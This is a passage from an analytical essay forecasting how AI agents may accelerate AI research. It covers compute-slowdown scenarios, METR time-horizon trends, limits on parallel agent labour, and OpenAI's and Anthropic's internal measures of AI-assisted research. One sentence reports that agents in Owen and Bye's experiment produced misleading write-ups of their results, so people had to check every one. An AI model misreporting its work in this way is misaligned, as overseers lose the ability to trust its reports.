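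The slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in the press. In it, OpenAI's compute stays near the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The comparison scenario continues the old trend.

| Milestone | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
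| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because models have to cover more of the distance to them after 2028. The last row comes from Whitfill and colleagues' test of the assumption that e stays constant. They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest models fell slightly below it. If that bend is real, each further gain takes more computing than the last.

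Their most disputable assumption is that experiments are the only input to better software, which means that no number of AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. When they added human researchers to the model, with staff growing 1.6× a year, halving the growth rate of compute still cut the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45%. They didn't model AI agents as researchers, though the number of agents can grow much faster than 1.6× a year.

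Progress has since been faster than in either of their scenarios. At METR's latest pace, models would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks around September 2027, two years earlier than in their scenario without a slowdown. For their formula to produce this pace, research compute would have to grow about 14× a year, but OpenAI's total compute grew between 3.2× and 4.5× in 2025.

Something other than the amount of computing must therefore have changed. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which would be a change in F. If that is the whole explanation, the faster pace may be temporary. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly. METR (2026) had put the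 doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in its January update. The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is somewhat longer, but METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, so growth may not have actually slowed.

The other candidate is AI's help with research, which the model excludes by assumption. The slowdown remains untested because the scenario has it starting only in about 2028. Even at the new pace, halving the growth rate now would delay one-month tasks by ten months and one-year tasks (2,000 hours) by 22 months.

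### Whether many AI workers add up

The workload threshold treats a million AI workers as a million times as useful as one. That works for answering a million customers' questions, but in research and engineering, some steps can't start until others finish, and extra workers can't shorten the wait.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes this argument about coding in a LessWrong post. If half of the work is something other than coding, and nothing can replace it, then even infinitely fast coding can at most double the output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the post's modelling assumptions. More generally, if a share s of a job can't go any faster and AI does the rest n times as fast,

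overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

| Share that can't go faster | Speed-up when the rest is 10× as fast | Speed-up when the rest is 1,000× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 20% | 3.6× | 5.0× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 20× |

If half the job is fixed, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises the overall speed by only a tenth. The fixed share can shrink as models learn to do more of the job, so improving the models may increase the speed more than running many extra copies.

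Copies of one model also tend to fail at the same things. METR examined a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would solve 99.9% of the tasks at least once. Given the results METR found, extra attempts can't be expected to solve much more than two thirds of them.

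Someone also has to find the successful attempt, which is easy if a program can test the answer. In Owen and Bye's experiment, people had to check every result because the write-ups were misleading. Checking a thousand such write-ups could take longer than doing the research.

It is unclear how much experiments limit progress. In the basic model of Whitfill and colleagues, adding researchers without adding chips achieves nothing. Ho and Whitfill ask what would happen if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, all worked on AI. They find that the existing answers rest on weak data. One of their estimates for OpenAI gives labour a weight of 0.67 in producing research and experimental compute a weight of 0.33. If the two can replace each other to that extent, a hundred times as much labour with the same compute raises the combined research input about 22-fold. If every idea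 needs a fixed amount of experimental compute, the extra labour barely raises that input. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, which may leave fewer for experiments.

Phil Trammell argues that even with plenty of chips, dividing up the work is a separate problem. If a task splits into a thousand independent parts, a second thousand workers won't help unless somebody finds a way to split it further.

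One reply is that AI workers can be faster as well as more numerous. METR finds that agents are typically several times as fast as people on tasks they complete, and speed helps with steps that have to happen in order. Suppose a project has ten such steps, each with two days of thinking followed by a one-day training run. A person would take 30 days. An AI that thinks five times as fast would take 14, which no number of human-speed copies could match if the steps can't be split. Even an AI that thought instantly would need ten days for the training runs.

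Another reply is that copies can share what they learn. Every person has to learn a job separately, while a lesson that developers train into a model reaches all its copies at once. Some evidence suggests that agents already spread knowledge around an organisation. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours. A drawback of shared training is that a mistaken lesson also reaches every copy.

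### A small crossover inside OpenAI

OpenAI has already recorded a crossover in working time. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the hours the company's coding agents ran with the hours its research staff worked. Before June 2026, the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

By October, the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May figure, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The August figure was per human workday. If researchers work five days a week, the October figure converts to about eight per human workday, so runtime more than doubled in about two months. Converted the same way, the May figure is 0.7, which fits OpenAI's statement that agents were still behind people before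 June.

Runtime adds up the hours of all the agents a researcher has running, including those that other agents have started. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the August figure as more than three days of "research output" for every human day, but the figure measures hours of activity. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours spread over several agents at once, and that OpenAI hasn't shown that they produced 3.1 times as much research. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much runtime as one that solves the problem in that time. Runtime can also understate what agents do, because a successful agent often does more in an hour than a person would.

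Success rates show how much of this activity was useful. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of the rise may come from researchers delegating different tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

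OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as productive as a full team without them, the agents make each person 1.67 times as productive, which is like adding two thirds more people. The agents ran for about eight workdays per human workday, so an agent-workday was worth about a twelfth of a human one. This is a rough figure from a hypothetical question. In another OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, which suggests that agents are worth more than the first survey implies.

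Li and Bye count agents' hours and put the crossover with paid work between late 2029 and mid-2031 if every chip runs agents. That is later than the workload threshold's central date of mid-2029, which is based on the computation models use per task. Discounting each agent-hour to a twelfth of a human hour would make Li and Bye's dates another 2.7 years later at 2.5× annual growth. This discount would presumably shrink as models improved.

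People at OpenAI still supplied most of the important ideas. Pretraining researchers credited every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working out ideas together with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Staff working on later training and safety monitoring credited only people. According to the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

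The effect on OpenAI's results so far looks small next to the growth in agents' runtime. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. Agents' runtime rose elevenfold in the last five months of the period that began in August 2025.

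METR found a much larger effect at Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's 11-week investigation. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research. If AI's contribution and the other contributions simply add, AI was responsible for about 40% of Anthropic's progress, or 18% to 53% across the range of speed-ups. Anthropic may therefore be close to the results threshold in its own research.

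That estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. But thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

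Any measure of results also arrives late. METR (2026) notes that outsiders can observe a capability gain only once a model has it. Most of the rise in OpenAI's agent runtime happened between June and October 2026, so its full effect on capability should appear in models released in 2027.
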